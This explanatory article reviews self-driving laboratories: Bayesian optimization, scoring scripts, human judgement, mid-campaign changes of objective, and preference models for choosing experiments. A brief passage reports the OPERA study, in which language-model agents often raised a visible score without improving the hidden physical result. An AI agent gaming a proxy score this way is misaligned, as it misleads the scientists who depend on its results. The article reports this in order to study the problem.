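# Human judgement and mid-campaign changes of objective in self-driving laboratories

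## How a self-driving laboratory uses an objective, and where people come in

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Research groups have built these laboratories for chemical synthesis, catalysts, formulation, protein engineering and process development, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). The idea goes back decades to chemical reactors that tuned their own settings, but *Driving school for self-driving labs* (Snapp and Brown, 2023) dates the rapid spread of more sophisticated systems to the late 2010s.

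A campaign is a sequence of experiments run towards one stated goal. The software needs that goal expressed as a number it can try to raise, called the objective, which people provide. Usually they write a formula for it before the campaign starts. They may instead look at samples while the campaign runs and say which ones they prefer, and a model turns these preferences into a number. Sometimes early results show that the formula was a bad one, and people change it during the campaign.

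### One turn of the loop

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, built a loop simple enough to follow by eye. A robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, and the goal is a mixture that absorbs light in the same way as a target mixture. One turn goes like this:

1. The software chooses four volumes that add up to 250 microlitres.
2. The robot pipettes the liquids into one well of a plastic plate and mixes them.
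3. A plate reader measures how much light the mixture absorbs at three wavelengths: 400, 600 and 700 nanometres.
4. A program compares the three readings with the target's three readings and reduces the gap to a single score, the mean squared error with a minus sign in front, so that zero is a perfect match.
5. The new result joins the earlier ones, the software updates its model, and the next turn begins.

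The physical part of a turn takes about four and a half minutes, and choosing the next mixture takes about 16 seconds. Each campaign had 48 turns, and the first 12 used random mixtures to give the model initial data. The loop came within the reader's measurement error of one target at turn 21 and of another at turn 34. It never got that close to a third, even though an exact match was possible because the targets were themselves random mixtures of the same liquids.

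Other campaigns follow the same steps with different machines. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) reviews one in which software set two gas pressures, the amount of water vapour and the temperature for growing carbon nanotubes. A script calculated the growth rate from the light that the tubes scattered, and the campaign found conditions for fast growth in about 100 experiments.

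### How the software chooses

Food colouring is cheap. Where one experiment costs a day of furnace time, nobody can afford to try every combination of settings, and a lot depends on choosing the next one well. The usual method is Bayesian optimization. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends it for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate and depend on fewer than 20 variables, and notes that it tolerates noise. The problem is to find

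x* = argmax f(x),

where x is a list of settings (the dye volumes, say), f(x) is the true score that those settings would earn, and x* is the list with the highest score. Nobody has a formula for f. The only way to learn its value at some x is to run the experiment, and the answer comes back with noise on it.

Bayesian optimization therefore works with a surrogate model, a probabilistic model that predicts results not yet measured. This is usually a Gaussian process. Given the data D collected so far, it assigns to every untested x a bell curve of plausible scores:

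f(x) | D ~ N(μ(x), σ²(x)).

Here μ(x) is the best guess and σ(x) is the uncertainty around it. Both rest on the assumption that similar settings give similar results. A function called the kernel measures how similar two settings are. Under one common kernel, results at settings one "length scale" apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length scales. The software normally estimates the length scale from the data. Snapp and Brown suggest thinking of the prediction as a weighted average of all earlier results and a prior guess, with nearby results weighted most. The uncertainty σ is small close to a measured point and large far from all of them, where the prediction returns to the prior guess.

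The acquisition function is the rule that turns these predictions into a choice of experiment. The easiest one to read is the upper confidence bound, which the nanotube campaign used:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x).

The software runs the experiment for which this sum is highest, and the operator sets κ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts 0.80 ± 0.02 for recipe A and 0.70 ± 0.10 for recipe B. With κ = 0.5, the sums are 0.81 for A and 0.75 for B, so the software chooses A. With κ = 2, they are 0.84 and 0.90, so it chooses B, which has the lower predicted score but might turn out much better. Papers differ on the formula. Snapp and Brown print it with σ² in place of σ, and in this example B would then overtake A only at a weight of about 10, instead of 1.25. A value of κ copied from one group's paper can therefore have a quite different effect in another group's code. Wakabayashi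 and Otsuka treat another rule, expected improvement, as the standard starting point. It calculates how much a candidate would beat the best score so far, averaged over the bell curve.

In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) proved that for an upper-confidence rule with many common kernels, the total shortfall against the best possible choice grows more slowly than the number of experiments. The average shortfall per experiment therefore shrinks towards zero. But the theorem applies to a given f, and no acquisition function helps to decide whether that f was worth maximizing.

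### The score as a stand-in

In the dye test, the instrument's readings need little processing to become a score. In many materials campaigns they need more. The instrument returns a spectrum, a diffraction pattern or an image, and an analysis script has to reduce it to the single number that the standard Gaussian process needs. *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments* (Harris, Vasudevan and Liu, 2024) calls such a script a scalarizer. In a campaign that grew thin films of tungsten diselenide, for instance, the script took the main peak in each film's Raman spectrum and divided the peak's height by its width, so tall, narrow peaks scored high.

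Researchers write the script before the campaign, based on what they expect to see. Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026) explain in *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation* that the algorithm therefore learns only from the script's output, not directly from the experiment. If the script misreads a kind of spectrum, collecting more spectra of that kind does not help.

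Harris and colleagues show how this happens with spectra of the light that hybrid organic-inorganic compounds give off. Their script reports the wavelength of the highest peak, which is a good guide to the material's band gap when the spectrum has one clean peak. For two of the compounds it returned nearly the same value, 415 and 418 nanometres, although one spectrum was strongly lopsided and the other had a second peak on its shoulder. These shapes are signs of different physics, and the two materials differ significantly. Noise and outliers can also mislead a script, but they are familiar problems that researchers can write checks for in advance, which they can't do for a phenomenon nobody has thought of.

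Such cases are unlikely to be rare. The upper confidence bound adds a bonus for uncertainty, which sends the loop into regions with little data, where the person who wrote the script had the least chance to anticipate the spectra. Wakabayashi and Otsuka therefore count the analysis procedure as part of the loop. In their view, defining the score sometimes matters more than choosing the algorithm, because Bayesian optimization can only optimize the quantity that people give it.

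Measuring a physical sample still establishes only the value of the measured property. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated science, the loop does not have the authority to decide whether that property is a good guide to the one that interests the scientists. Even a fully autonomous platform cannot detect a kind of failure that none of its instruments measures.

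A loophole is a way to score well on the objective without getting what the scientists wanted. Even the dye test has one, because measurements at three wavelengths do not fully determine a colour. Qin and colleagues ran each target twice, once with Bayesian optimization and once with a language-model agent that chose the mixtures. On the second target, both methods produced mixtures that matched the target to within the instrument's measurement error at all three wavelengths. The two mixtures are visibly different colours, so at most one of them can look like the target.

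Scores vary greatly in how easily they can be raised without any physical improvement. *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulated optical experiments by comparing the visible score with a physical result hidden from the language-model agents making the choices. When the agents received only the score, 23.6% of their decisions raised it without improving the physical result. The share rose to 39.0% when the instructions told them to put the score first. Giving the agents separate readings of the physical conditions that the score left out cut the two rates to 0.9% and 1.9%. In a beam-shaping task, the score could rise while light moved outside the intended region, because the formula did not fully count stray light. The mismatch was less frequent in interferometry, where a better fit to the recorded fringes more often went with a better reconstruction. The percentages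 come from simulations with language-model agents and do not carry over to a Gaussian process on a real bench, but the risk of a mismatch there probably still depends on what the score omits.

### When people supply the goal

Most campaigns set the objective before they begin. Snapp and Brown observed in 2023 that in most published campaigns, meaningful human involvement ended with the set-up, apart from restocking materials. The scientists therefore have to write everything they care about, including trade-offs, into the script at the start. If the objective is a weighted sum of strength and cost, for example, they have to decide how much strength is worth relative to cost before anyone has seen a sample.

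People can also judge candidates during the run. In the method of Biswas and colleagues, a microscopist compares each new spectrum with a few earlier ones and votes for the better of each pair. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for Bayesian optimization to maximize, so nobody has to write a formula for what makes a spectrum good. Harris and colleagues use human judgement more sparingly. In a simulated test, an expert rated the raw spectra from 1 to 10 after every nine experiments. A second Gaussian process closed off regions where it predicted low ratings, but the script still calculated its score in the same way.

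Objective revision is a change to what a campaign optimizes, made after people have seen results. Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out that Bayesian optimization conventionally assumes a fixed objective, while in real research an unexpected observation may call for a new one, and they list this problem among the field's open challenges. Snapp and Brown treat such changes as part of running a campaign. Their campaign on the mechanics of 3D-printed structures took two years and more than 25,000 experiments, and they adjusted many settings along the way. They consider "hands-off" operation reasonable for a campaign of a few days but increasingly unrealistic for one of weeks or months. They advise operators to keep six settings under review. One is the metric that defines performance, and others include the range of parameters and the acquisition function.

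Changing some of those settings, such as raising κ or widening a temperature range, affects how the campaign searches. A new metric changes the objective itself, so the scores already recorded no longer measure what the campaign is searching for. Judging and revising can also overlap, because a judge whose taste shifts after fifty samples has revised the objective without changing any code.

### What a change of objective puts in doubt

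Changing the objective mid-campaign can make the reported results misleading. Reports commonly plot the running best, the highest score reached so far, against the number of experiments. Many also give an acceleration factor, which is how many times fewer experiments a method needs than a reference method to reach the same score. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, found a median acceleration factor of 6 across the literature. Both measures depend on scoring every experiment with the same formula. If a team changes the formula after experiment 60 and the running best jumps at experiment 61, the sample may be better, or the new formula may just give higher scores. A reference run scored with the old formula is also no longer a fair comparison.

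The other question is whether the loop was autonomous. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, describe these laboratories as working towards "human-directed goals" without requiring any direct human intervention. An intervention is any human action that changes how a campaign proceeds after it has started. If a scientist rewrites the score after experiment 60, the change only partly fits this description, because it directs the goal but is also an intervention.

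Snapp and Brown say that the experimenter takes part in the process "without being in the loop", since the machines never have to wait for a decision. This is right about timing, but less convincing about who deserves credit if the good sample turned up only after a person had changed what counted as good. Qin and colleagues reported six campaigns without any manual intervention, but nobody had a reason to change the goal of their task. For harder cases, Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend that authors report manual interventions and the baseline behind any claimed acceleration. Without that information, readers can't settle the question of timing or of credit.

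## Choosing what to ask the scientist

The choice of what to ask scientists during a campaign, and how often, depends largely on whether their answers define the goal or only guide the search. If a microscopist picks the more interesting of two spectra and no instrument measures "interesting", the picks define the goal, and a careless one changes it. If a chemist calls a recipe promising and an instrument then measures its conductivity, a bad guess wastes an experiment or two before the measurements correct it.

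The table lists the main forms of input in roughly the order a planner would consider them. All of them can define the goal except the last, which is advice.

| What the scientist gives | What one answer tells the model | Time it takes | When it suits the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written score | How to score every sample, past and future | A block of work before the start, then none | An instrument measures the property that matters |
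| A rating | Where one sample stands on a fixed scale | One look at each sample | Each level of the scale has a visible meaning |
| A comparison | Which of two samples is better, but not by how much | One look at each pair, with several pairs per sample | Scientists recognise quality but can't put a number on it |
| A ranking of three or more | The order of every pair in the set | More per answer, less per pair | Samples arrive in batches |
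| A target pattern | What a good spectrum or image looks like | Frequent votes early on, then none | The goal is a recognisable shape |
| Advice about recipes | Where to look first | Anything from one session to a choice every round | An instrument measures the goal, and experiments are few |

### What a formula can cover

A lab should usually try a written score before asking scientists to judge results. Once the score exists, it takes none of the scientists' time and gives the same number for the same data throughout the campaign. If a sensor measures the property that matters, or something close to it, human judgement takes extra time and adds noise.

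A formula can also cover goals that don't look like a number. Many users of large X-ray facilities want to know how a material changes across a range of conditions and have no single property to maximize. Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, consulted staff and users at one such facility, NSLS-II, about which measurements they find worth making. They turned the answers into a formula for the value of a measurement:

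U(xᵢ) = Σⱼ g(yᵢ, yⱼ) · exp(−½ [h(xᵢ, xⱼ) / h_min(xᵢ)]²).

Here yᵢ is the spectrum or diffraction pattern measured at settings xᵢ, g is the difference between two patterns, h is the distance between two settings, and h_min is the distance from xᵢ to its nearest measured neighbour. The exponential makes distant measurements count for less. In an invented example, measurements at four evenly spaced temperatures give readings of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The two middle measurements, on either side of the jump, each have a value of 0.74, and the outer two each have 0.15. Bayesian optimization of this value therefore puts more measurements around the jump.

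In two simulated tests, the method reconstructed the material's phases with roughly a tenth of the error of an evenly spaced grid. It did less well on real scattering data from barium titanate, whose phase changes are subtle and look gradual. A grid reconstructed the composition at least as well on these data, and the method concentrated on the transitions only after the group had based g on neural networks trained to recognise the phases. Noise can also register as change. For 375 nanoparticle syntheses that scientists had chosen themselves, the group used the value only to colour a map of the results, which showed where the spectra changed fastest. In all four cases, people used their judgement to design the formula, which then gave each sample's value without anyone having to rate it.

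### Ratings, comparisons and rankings

Scientists can easily see some faults that are hard to write a rule for. In *Multi-objective Bayesian optimization with human-in-the-loop for flexible neuromorphic electronics fabrication*, Dunn, Meza-Arroyo and colleagues (2026) used flashes of light to turn a coating on plastic into an insulating oxide film. The lamp's five settings allow more than 4 million combinations. Only 10 of the first 30 combinations produced working devices. The failures yielded no electrical data, so the software treated those regions of the settings as unexplored and kept returning to them. Of its next 15 choices, 10 also failed.

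The researchers then scored every film by eye: −1 for unconverted, −0.5 for partly converted, 0 for converted, +0.5 for partly burned and +1 for burned. The software used a Gaussian process to predict these scores and penalised settings whose predicted score was far from zero. Starting again from the same 30 films, it chose 10 new combinations, and 9 worked. Each version was run only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain, though chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide.

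A −1 at low energy and a +1 at high energy suggest that a good film lies somewhere in between, whereas a yes-or-no label would record only that both films failed. It probably also helped that each level had a visible meaning. On a scale of how interesting a spectrum is, no visible difference separates a 6 from a 7, so a judge's use of the scale can drift.

A comparison needs no scale, but it gives the model at most one bit of information, while a five-level rating gives up to 2.3 bits. Comparisons also take time. In a laser fusion study, two physicists supplied 100 pairwise labels in about an hour (Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*). At that pace, comparing all 1,225 pairs in a 50-sample campaign would take about 12 hours. Biswas and colleagues avoid this by fixing the number of votes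 for each new spectrum, one of which always compares it with the current best. Three votes per sample would reduce the total to about an hour and a half.

Ranking gets more information from each look at the samples, because putting five samples in order gives the results of ten pairwise comparisons. These results are not independent, however, and misjudging one sample can make four of them wrong.

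When the goal is a shape, scientists can build up a target pattern instead. In *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system*, Biswas, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a system in which researchers build the target by voting early in a microscope run. Once the researchers are satisfied with the target, the search continues without them. Biswas and colleagues later acknowledged that an interesting pattern may first appear after the voting has stopped.

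### Do people compare better than they rate?

Papers on preference learning commonly assume that people are bad at sensing absolute magnitudes and find it much easier to say which of two options they prefer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) state this in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, and Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023) start from the same premise in *Looping in the Human*. Both papers rely on classic psychology by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and the first also cites Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic.

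Much of that research concerned gambles and estimates of probability, which are very different from laboratory work. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people often choose one bet and then put a higher price on the other. This is good evidence that the form of a question changes the answer, but it doesn't establish that the choice is more reliable than the price. Neither of the two optimization papers reports repeating its task with ratings, so they don't show whether choices are more reliable than ratings.

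Comparisons may be useful even if they aren't very reliable. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues simulated judges who picked the better of two recipes 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. In most of their tasks, 75% accuracy gave clearly better results than guessing. However, the five-level scores for oxide films worked well without any comparisons. Comparisons therefore seem most worth using when a scale would have no visible landmarks, and less so when the scientist can plainly see whether a film is burned.

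### Advice about recipes

A scientist's advice helps most at the start of a campaign. Adesiji and colleagues describe a test in which 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimizer tried to raise the yield of the same reaction. The chemists achieved 15% higher yields over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimizer had overtaken them on average.

The method of Adachi and colleagues, called CoExBO, follows this pattern by letting the expert's influence fade:

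1. Before the search, the expert looks at 100 random pairs of recipes and says which of each pair is more likely to be the best. A Gaussian process learns a map of the expert's preferences from the answers.
2. In each round, the software proposes two recipes. It bases one on the measurements alone and the other on the measurements and the preference map together.
3. The software shows how much each ingredient contributed to each proposal, and the expert picks one.
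4. The experiment runs, and both models learn from the round.

In the combined prediction, the preference map has the weight

w = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_p² + γt²σ_f²),

where σ_f is the uncertainty of the model of the measurements, σ_p is the uncertainty of the preference map, t is the number of the round, and γ sets how fast the influence fades. An unsure preference map counts for little from the start. If the two uncertainties are equal and γ is 0.01, as in the paper, the map's weight is 50% in round 1, 33% in round 10 and 6% in round 40.

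Because the weight tends to zero, the authors could prove a "no-harm guarantee" that the method eventually performs like ordinary Bayesian optimization, even with hostile advice. They accept that advice can make the early rounds worse, which matters because many campaigns last little longer than that.

Four battery researchers tried the method on two electrolyte problems, one with familiar ingredients and one with a combination none of them knew. The tests ran on a laptop. Together, the researchers and the software found good mixtures faster than eight other methods, and the explanations raised the share of correct picks. The researchers used the system very differently. One relied heavily on the software's suggestions at first, while another stuck to personal preferences even after the model had improved. Four participants are too few to show how common either habit is.

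In 2026, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues changed how this method collects preferences. Experts resist labelling many random pairs, so the physicists first marked out ranges of settings they considered promising and then compared pairs from within them. The search could still try settings outside those ranges. The group also trained the model of the measurements on related simulations beforehand. On a simulated fusion target, their version found the best laser pulse in 4 shots, while the other methods took 9.

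The advice alone doesn't explain that gain, because one of the slower methods used the same kinds of pre-trained model and advice but kept CoExBO's acquisition function. The new method also lets the expert's influence fade to nothing, but that long-run guarantee offers little protection to a team that can run only ten experiments.

Advice can take other forms. In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024), the software proposes several promising but distinct experiments and the expert chooses among them. Del Rio Chanona (2025) presented a version in which a language model supports the expert's choice. In *Human-in-the-loop for Bayesian autonomous materials phase mapping* (Adams, McDannald and colleagues, 2024), users can mark where they expect phase boundaries and how sure they are. In *BO-Muse* (Gupta, Shilton and colleagues, 2023), the expert leads,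 and the software suggests something new when the expert keeps choosing similar experiments.

Some input that looks like advice is actually part of the goal. In *More trustworthy Bayesian optimization of materials properties*, Tiihonen, Filstroff and colleagues (2022) studied a search for films of perovskite, a solar-cell material, that survive heat, damp and light. These films turn yellow as they degrade, so the objective was to minimize the total colour change during an ageing test. The group simulated campaigns instead of making new films. A model fitted to the stability of 112 films from an earlier campaign stood in for the experiment. The scientist was represented by a second model, fitted to quality grades that the first author had given to photographs of 56 of those films without knowing their compositions.

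Ordinary Bayesian optimization often ended up in the wrong region. Films there tended to separate into different phases before the test began, and some were already yellow, so they had little colour left to change and could score as stable. To avoid this, the software asked the scientist to grade a sample when it was far from any graded one and the predicted stability changed steeply nearby. It then multiplied the acquisition function by the estimated probability that a film would be good. With about 5% of the samples graded, the search was closer to the right composition after 15 rounds than ordinary Bayesian optimization was after 100, and grading every sample added little.

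The best stability score, however, improved at about the same rate with and without the grades. The grades instead added a requirement that the score had left out, namely that the film should be sound before the test begins. A team that uses grades this way should describe them as part of its objective.

The same study partly supports the argument for sensors. The grades mostly followed how yellow a film looked, which the photographs already recorded. A rule based on the first photograph might have worked as well, although somebody had to notice the yellow films before anyone could write it. Thermodynamic calculations also identified the bad region. The authors regard the human grades as a rougher substitute for these calculations, but the calculations take a lot of computing.

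### Whether the loop waits

A loop that waits for a scientist's answers can run no faster than the scientist gives them. If an experiment takes five minutes, a laboratory that never waits can run 288 a day, while one that needs an answer each time can run at most 96 in an eight-hour working day. If an experiment takes a day, waiting a few minutes for an answer barely delays the work.

The form of input partly determines whether the loop has to wait for the scientist. In CoExBO the expert chooses which recipe to run, so the loop has to wait for that choice or proceed without it. In the perovskite study the expert gives grades instead, and the search continues if a grade is late and uses it whenever it arrives.

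*How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed for expert answers that arrive late and only occasionally. One process runs the experiments. A separate one shows the expert pairs of past candidates and updates a preference model whenever an answer comes in. The first process adds the latest preference prediction, multiplied by a fixed weight, to its own prediction of the score. The paper lists the perovskite method among methods that wait for the expert's answer, but the perovskite researchers' description of their method contradicts this.

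In the simulations, a simulated expert labelled three pairs in about one round out of ten, or fewer than 100 pairs per campaign on average. That was enough to improve the Gaussian-process search on all four mathematical test functions. But the expert ranked candidates by their distance from the true optimum, so it knew far more than a real chemist does. A more realistic test on three drug-discovery datasets took its answers from a model of 35 chemists' preferences, and a few answers usefully guided the search there too. Choosing pairs with a rule meant to find the most informative ones worked worse than choosing at random.

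On one function, the feedback worsened a search that used a neural-network surrogate. The authors blame the fixed weight and recommend reducing it as measurements accumulate. If the weight never falls, the advice also acts as a second objective, and the search moved towards candidates the simulated expert preferred even when they were away from the optimum. This is useful if the preference reflects a real advantage, such as ease of synthesis, but harmful if it is only a hunch.

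Waiting for the scientist is harder to avoid when judgements define the goal, because a sample without a judgement has no score. Biswas and colleagues use a model trained on earlier votes to predict votes in the meantime, and the expert corrects the predictions at intervals. Another option is to ask only when the answer is likely to matter. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) suggests asking when the model is very uncertain, or when the acquisition function scores several candidates equally.

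A team can also schedule pauses to review results. In *Human-AI collaborative autonomous synthesis with pulsed laser deposition for remote epitaxy* (2025), researchers grew 37 films in six phases and held a review after each phase. Within a phase, the software proposed films one at a time without waiting for an opinion on each one. In the first review, the researchers found an early outlier that had badly skewed the surrogate model. Asking which film looked better probably would not have uncovered this problem.

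## Turning comparisons into a utility and choosing the next experiment

When a scientist's comparisons define the goal, a campaign collects wins and losses, but Bayesian optimization needs a number to maximize. Preferential Bayesian optimization gets that number by assuming that the scientist attaches a hidden value, called utility, to every candidate. The scientist usually picks the candidate with the higher utility but sometimes makes a mistake. Software estimates the utilities from the scientist's answers and uses them to decide which samples to show the scientist next.

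### From wins to a number

Most methods connect utilities to answers with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If candidates a and b have utilities u_a and u_b, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_a − u_b))).

When two samples have equal utility, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The chance of choosing the better sample is 73% when the utilities differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 99.3% when they differ by 5. Mistakes are therefore common when the utilities are close and become rare as the gap grows.

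Estimation uses the formula in reverse, to find the gap from the results of comparisons. If a beats b in two comparisons out of three, the best-fitting gap is ln 2, or about 0.69, because it makes the probability that a wins two-thirds. If a wins all three, the estimate is infinite, because a larger gap always makes that result more probable. A gap of 3 gives it a probability of 86%, and a gap of 5 gives 98%. This problem is very common in campaigns, because the person judging seldom compares the same pair twice, and one win out of one also gives an infinite estimate.

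A prior solves the problem by making very large gaps improbable from the start. If each utility has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable gap is 0.67 after one win, 0.40 after two wins in three, and 1.29 after three wins in three.

Methods based on Gaussian processes often use the probit model instead. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, write it as

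P(a beats b) = Φ((u_a − u_b) / (√2 λ)),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve and λ is the size of the judge's error. The idea behind it is that the judge perceives each sample's utility with a random error of standard deviation λ and picks whichever seems higher. The √2 appears because two errors enter every comparison. With λ = 1, a gap of 1 gives 76%, close to the Bradley-Terry figure, and the two models rarely lead to different conclusions.

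Neither model lets the judge answer "I can't tell". *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Päiväkumpu and colleagues, 2025) adds that answer to the probit model with a threshold γ, so the judge reports a preference only if the perceived gap is larger than γ. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, two equally good samples produce "can't tell" 28% of the time. If a is better by 1, the judge picks a 64% of the time, picks b 14% of the time, and can't tell in the other 22%. The software estimates γ from the answers along with the model's other settings. In the paper's simulations, this method clearly outperformed two others once 10–20% of the answers were "can't tell". That answer is useful because it shows that the two utilities are close. If the judge had to choose between equal samples, the choice would be random, but the model would still treat it as a preference.

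### Only differences count

Adding 10 to every utility changes neither the gaps between utilities nor the probability of any answer. Comparisons therefore cannot establish a utility's absolute level. Xu and colleagues note this limit of their own method, which gradually learns the differences between samples but not their absolute values.

The unit of utility is arbitrary too. Doubling all the utilities, the judge's error and the threshold leaves every probability unchanged, so Erarslan and colleagues fix the size of the error by convention. In the Bradley-Terry model, the unit depends on how consistent the judge is. If one judge prefers sample a to sample b 73% of the time and a more careful judge does so 88% of the time, the fitted differences in utility are 1 and 2, although the judges may agree on how good each sample is.

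Utilities from separate campaigns can't be compared directly. Suppose the best sample has a utility of 2.3 in a March campaign and 1.7 in a June campaign. The March sample isn't necessarily better, because the two utility scales have different zeros and possibly different units. To find out which is better, a judge has to compare samples from March with samples from June.

The same difficulty can arise within a campaign if the judge compares samples only with others from the same region of recipes. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms that search a continuous range of options using only comparisons. The researchers found that estimates from different regions have no common scale, and solved this by comparing every option in a round with the same reference option. A laboratory can do much the same by keeping one stable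 sample and including it in some of the comparisons.

### A Gaussian process over recipes

So far each sample has had a separate utility, which doesn't help predict the utility of a recipe nobody has made. Preferential methods therefore place a Gaussian process over the recipes, as ordinary Bayesian optimization does, but use it to model the hidden utility u(x) instead of a measured score. The kernel again makes similar recipes have similar utilities.

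This lets one answer inform predictions about many other pairs. Suppose the judge prefers recipe a to a very different recipe b. The utility of a third recipe, one length scale from a, has a correlation of 0.61 with a's utility. The difference in utility between the third recipe and b then has a correlation of 0.80 with the difference between a and b, because b is part of both. The judge's answer is therefore good evidence that the third recipe would also beat b.

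The calculation is harder than with measured scores. The posterior, which is the model's distribution over possible utilities once the answers are in, has the form

p(u | answers) ∝ p(u) × P(answer 1 | u) × P(answer 2 | u) × …

When the data are measurements with bell-shaped noise, every factor on the right is a bell curve, so their product is also a bell curve, and an exact formula gives its mean and variance. The probability of a comparison, however, is an S-shaped curve. Multiplying it by a bell curve gives a lopsided curve, and the product of many such factors has no simple formula.

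The software therefore replaces the lopsided posterior with a bell curve. Lin and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which finds the posterior's peak and fits a bell curve with the same curvature there. Erarslan and colleagues use variational inference, which searches for the bell curve closest to the posterior as a whole. Some methods keep the skewed shape, but the one Xu and colleagues tested got stuck on mediocre solutions because it treated every answer as certainly correct.

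Unlike a measurement, a comparison reduces uncertainty only about the difference in utility between two samples. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) points out that uncertainty about each sample's own utility stays high. An acquisition function written for measured scores can therefore perform poorly when the data are comparisons.

A model fitted to pairwise comparisons can also use rankings. If the judge puts three samples in the order a, b, c, the software records three pairs: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. The supplement to *Preferential Bayesian Optimization Improves the Efficiency of Printing Objects* (2025) describes this conversion, which assumes that the judge's preferences are not circular (a over b, b over c, but c over a). The conversion also treats the three pairs as independent, so for three equally good samples the pairwise model gives each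 of the six possible orders a probability of 1/8. The remaining 2/8 goes to the two circular results, which a ranking can never produce. The model therefore probably slightly understates the uncertainty in the fitted utilities.

If the judge names only the best of several samples, the software can record a win over each of the others or use a formula that handles the whole choice at once. In *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the probability of choosing sample i is exp(u_i/λ) divided by the sum of exp(u_j/λ) over all the samples shown. With two samples and λ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model again.

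### Choosing the next pair

The judge's time is limited, so the software should ask about pairs whose answers are likely to help. Picking the pair with the most uncertain answer is tempting but wasteful, since it can mean asking which of two terrible samples is less terrible. Lin and colleagues propose an acquisition function called the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

EUBO(x₁, x₂) = E[max(u(x₁), u(x₂))].

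It is the utility that the better of the two recipes would have, averaged over everything the model considers plausible. The larger of two numbers equals the second plus whatever the first has over it, so for bell-curve utilities the average works out as

E[max] = μ₂ + m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two predicted utilities, m = μ₁ − μ₂, s is the standard deviation of the difference, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

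Suppose the software has to choose between two pairs:

- The first pair has predicted utilities of 1.0 and 1.0, and the difference is fairly well known, with s = 0.5. The formula gives 1.0 + 0 + 0.5 × 0.399, or about 1.20.
- The second pair has predicted utilities of 1.0 and 0.8, with s = 1.5. The formula gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.553 + 1.5 × 0.395, or about 1.50.

The software asks about the second pair, even though its average predicted utility is lower, because one of the two recipes may turn out to be much better than predicted. But uncertainty alone isn't enough. A pair with the same s of 1.5 but predicted utilities of −1.0 and −1.0 scores about −0.40, so the software doesn't choose it. A pair of nearly identical recipes also scores low, because their utilities rise and fall together, which makes s close to zero.

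Suppose the judge has time for one more question, after which the software must recommend the recipe with the highest predicted utility. Lin and colleagues proved that if the judge makes no mistakes, the best question is to compare the pair with the highest EUBO. Astudillo and colleagues extended the result to larger sets. They also showed that if the judge makes Bradley-Terry errors, asking about the pair with the highest EUBO is at most 0.28 units of utility worse than asking an error-free judge the best question. These results cover only one question, so they don't show that choosing every question this way produces the best series.

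Expected improvement can fail when the utility of the current best recipe is already well known. That recipe has almost no expected improvement over itself, so the rule leaves it out of the comparisons. New recipes are then compared only with each other, and nobody learns whether any of them beats the current best. Astudillo and colleagues constructed a case in which this keeps the search at least a fixed distance from the optimum. They also simulated a situation familiar to many laboratories, in which a team has a good standard recipe and wants a better one. Expected improvement stalled there, while EUBO kept making progress.

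Noisy expected improvement also averages over the uncertainty about the current best. The printing researchers chose a version of it after simulating eight acquisition functions, with 100 campaigns of 80 experiments for each condition. Most of the eight performed about equally well. The stall doesn't seem to have been a problem, because the recipes the rule selected almost always included one close to the current best.

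Astudillo and colleagues found larger differences. Across 150 questions with two options each, EUBO did best on five of their six test problems, beating noisy expected improvement among other methods. The results probably differ because the printing simulations used a utility with a single smooth peak, while several of Astudillo and colleagues' test functions had many. A team that expects one broad optimum and plans a short campaign can probably use either method. EUBO is the safer choice for a long campaign or one that starts from a good standard recipe.

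Both groups found that showing more than two options helps. In the printing simulations, three options gave better results than two. Five were little better than three, although in that case the simulated judge named only the winner. Astudillo and colleagues found a clear improvement from two options to four and a smaller, less consistent one from four to six.

Thompson sampling chooses each pair by drawing two utility functions at random from the posterior and taking the recipe at the peak of each. The judge then compares the two recipes. Early on, the functions differ widely and their peaks are far apart. As answers accumulate, the peaks move closer together and the comparisons concentrate on the best recipes.

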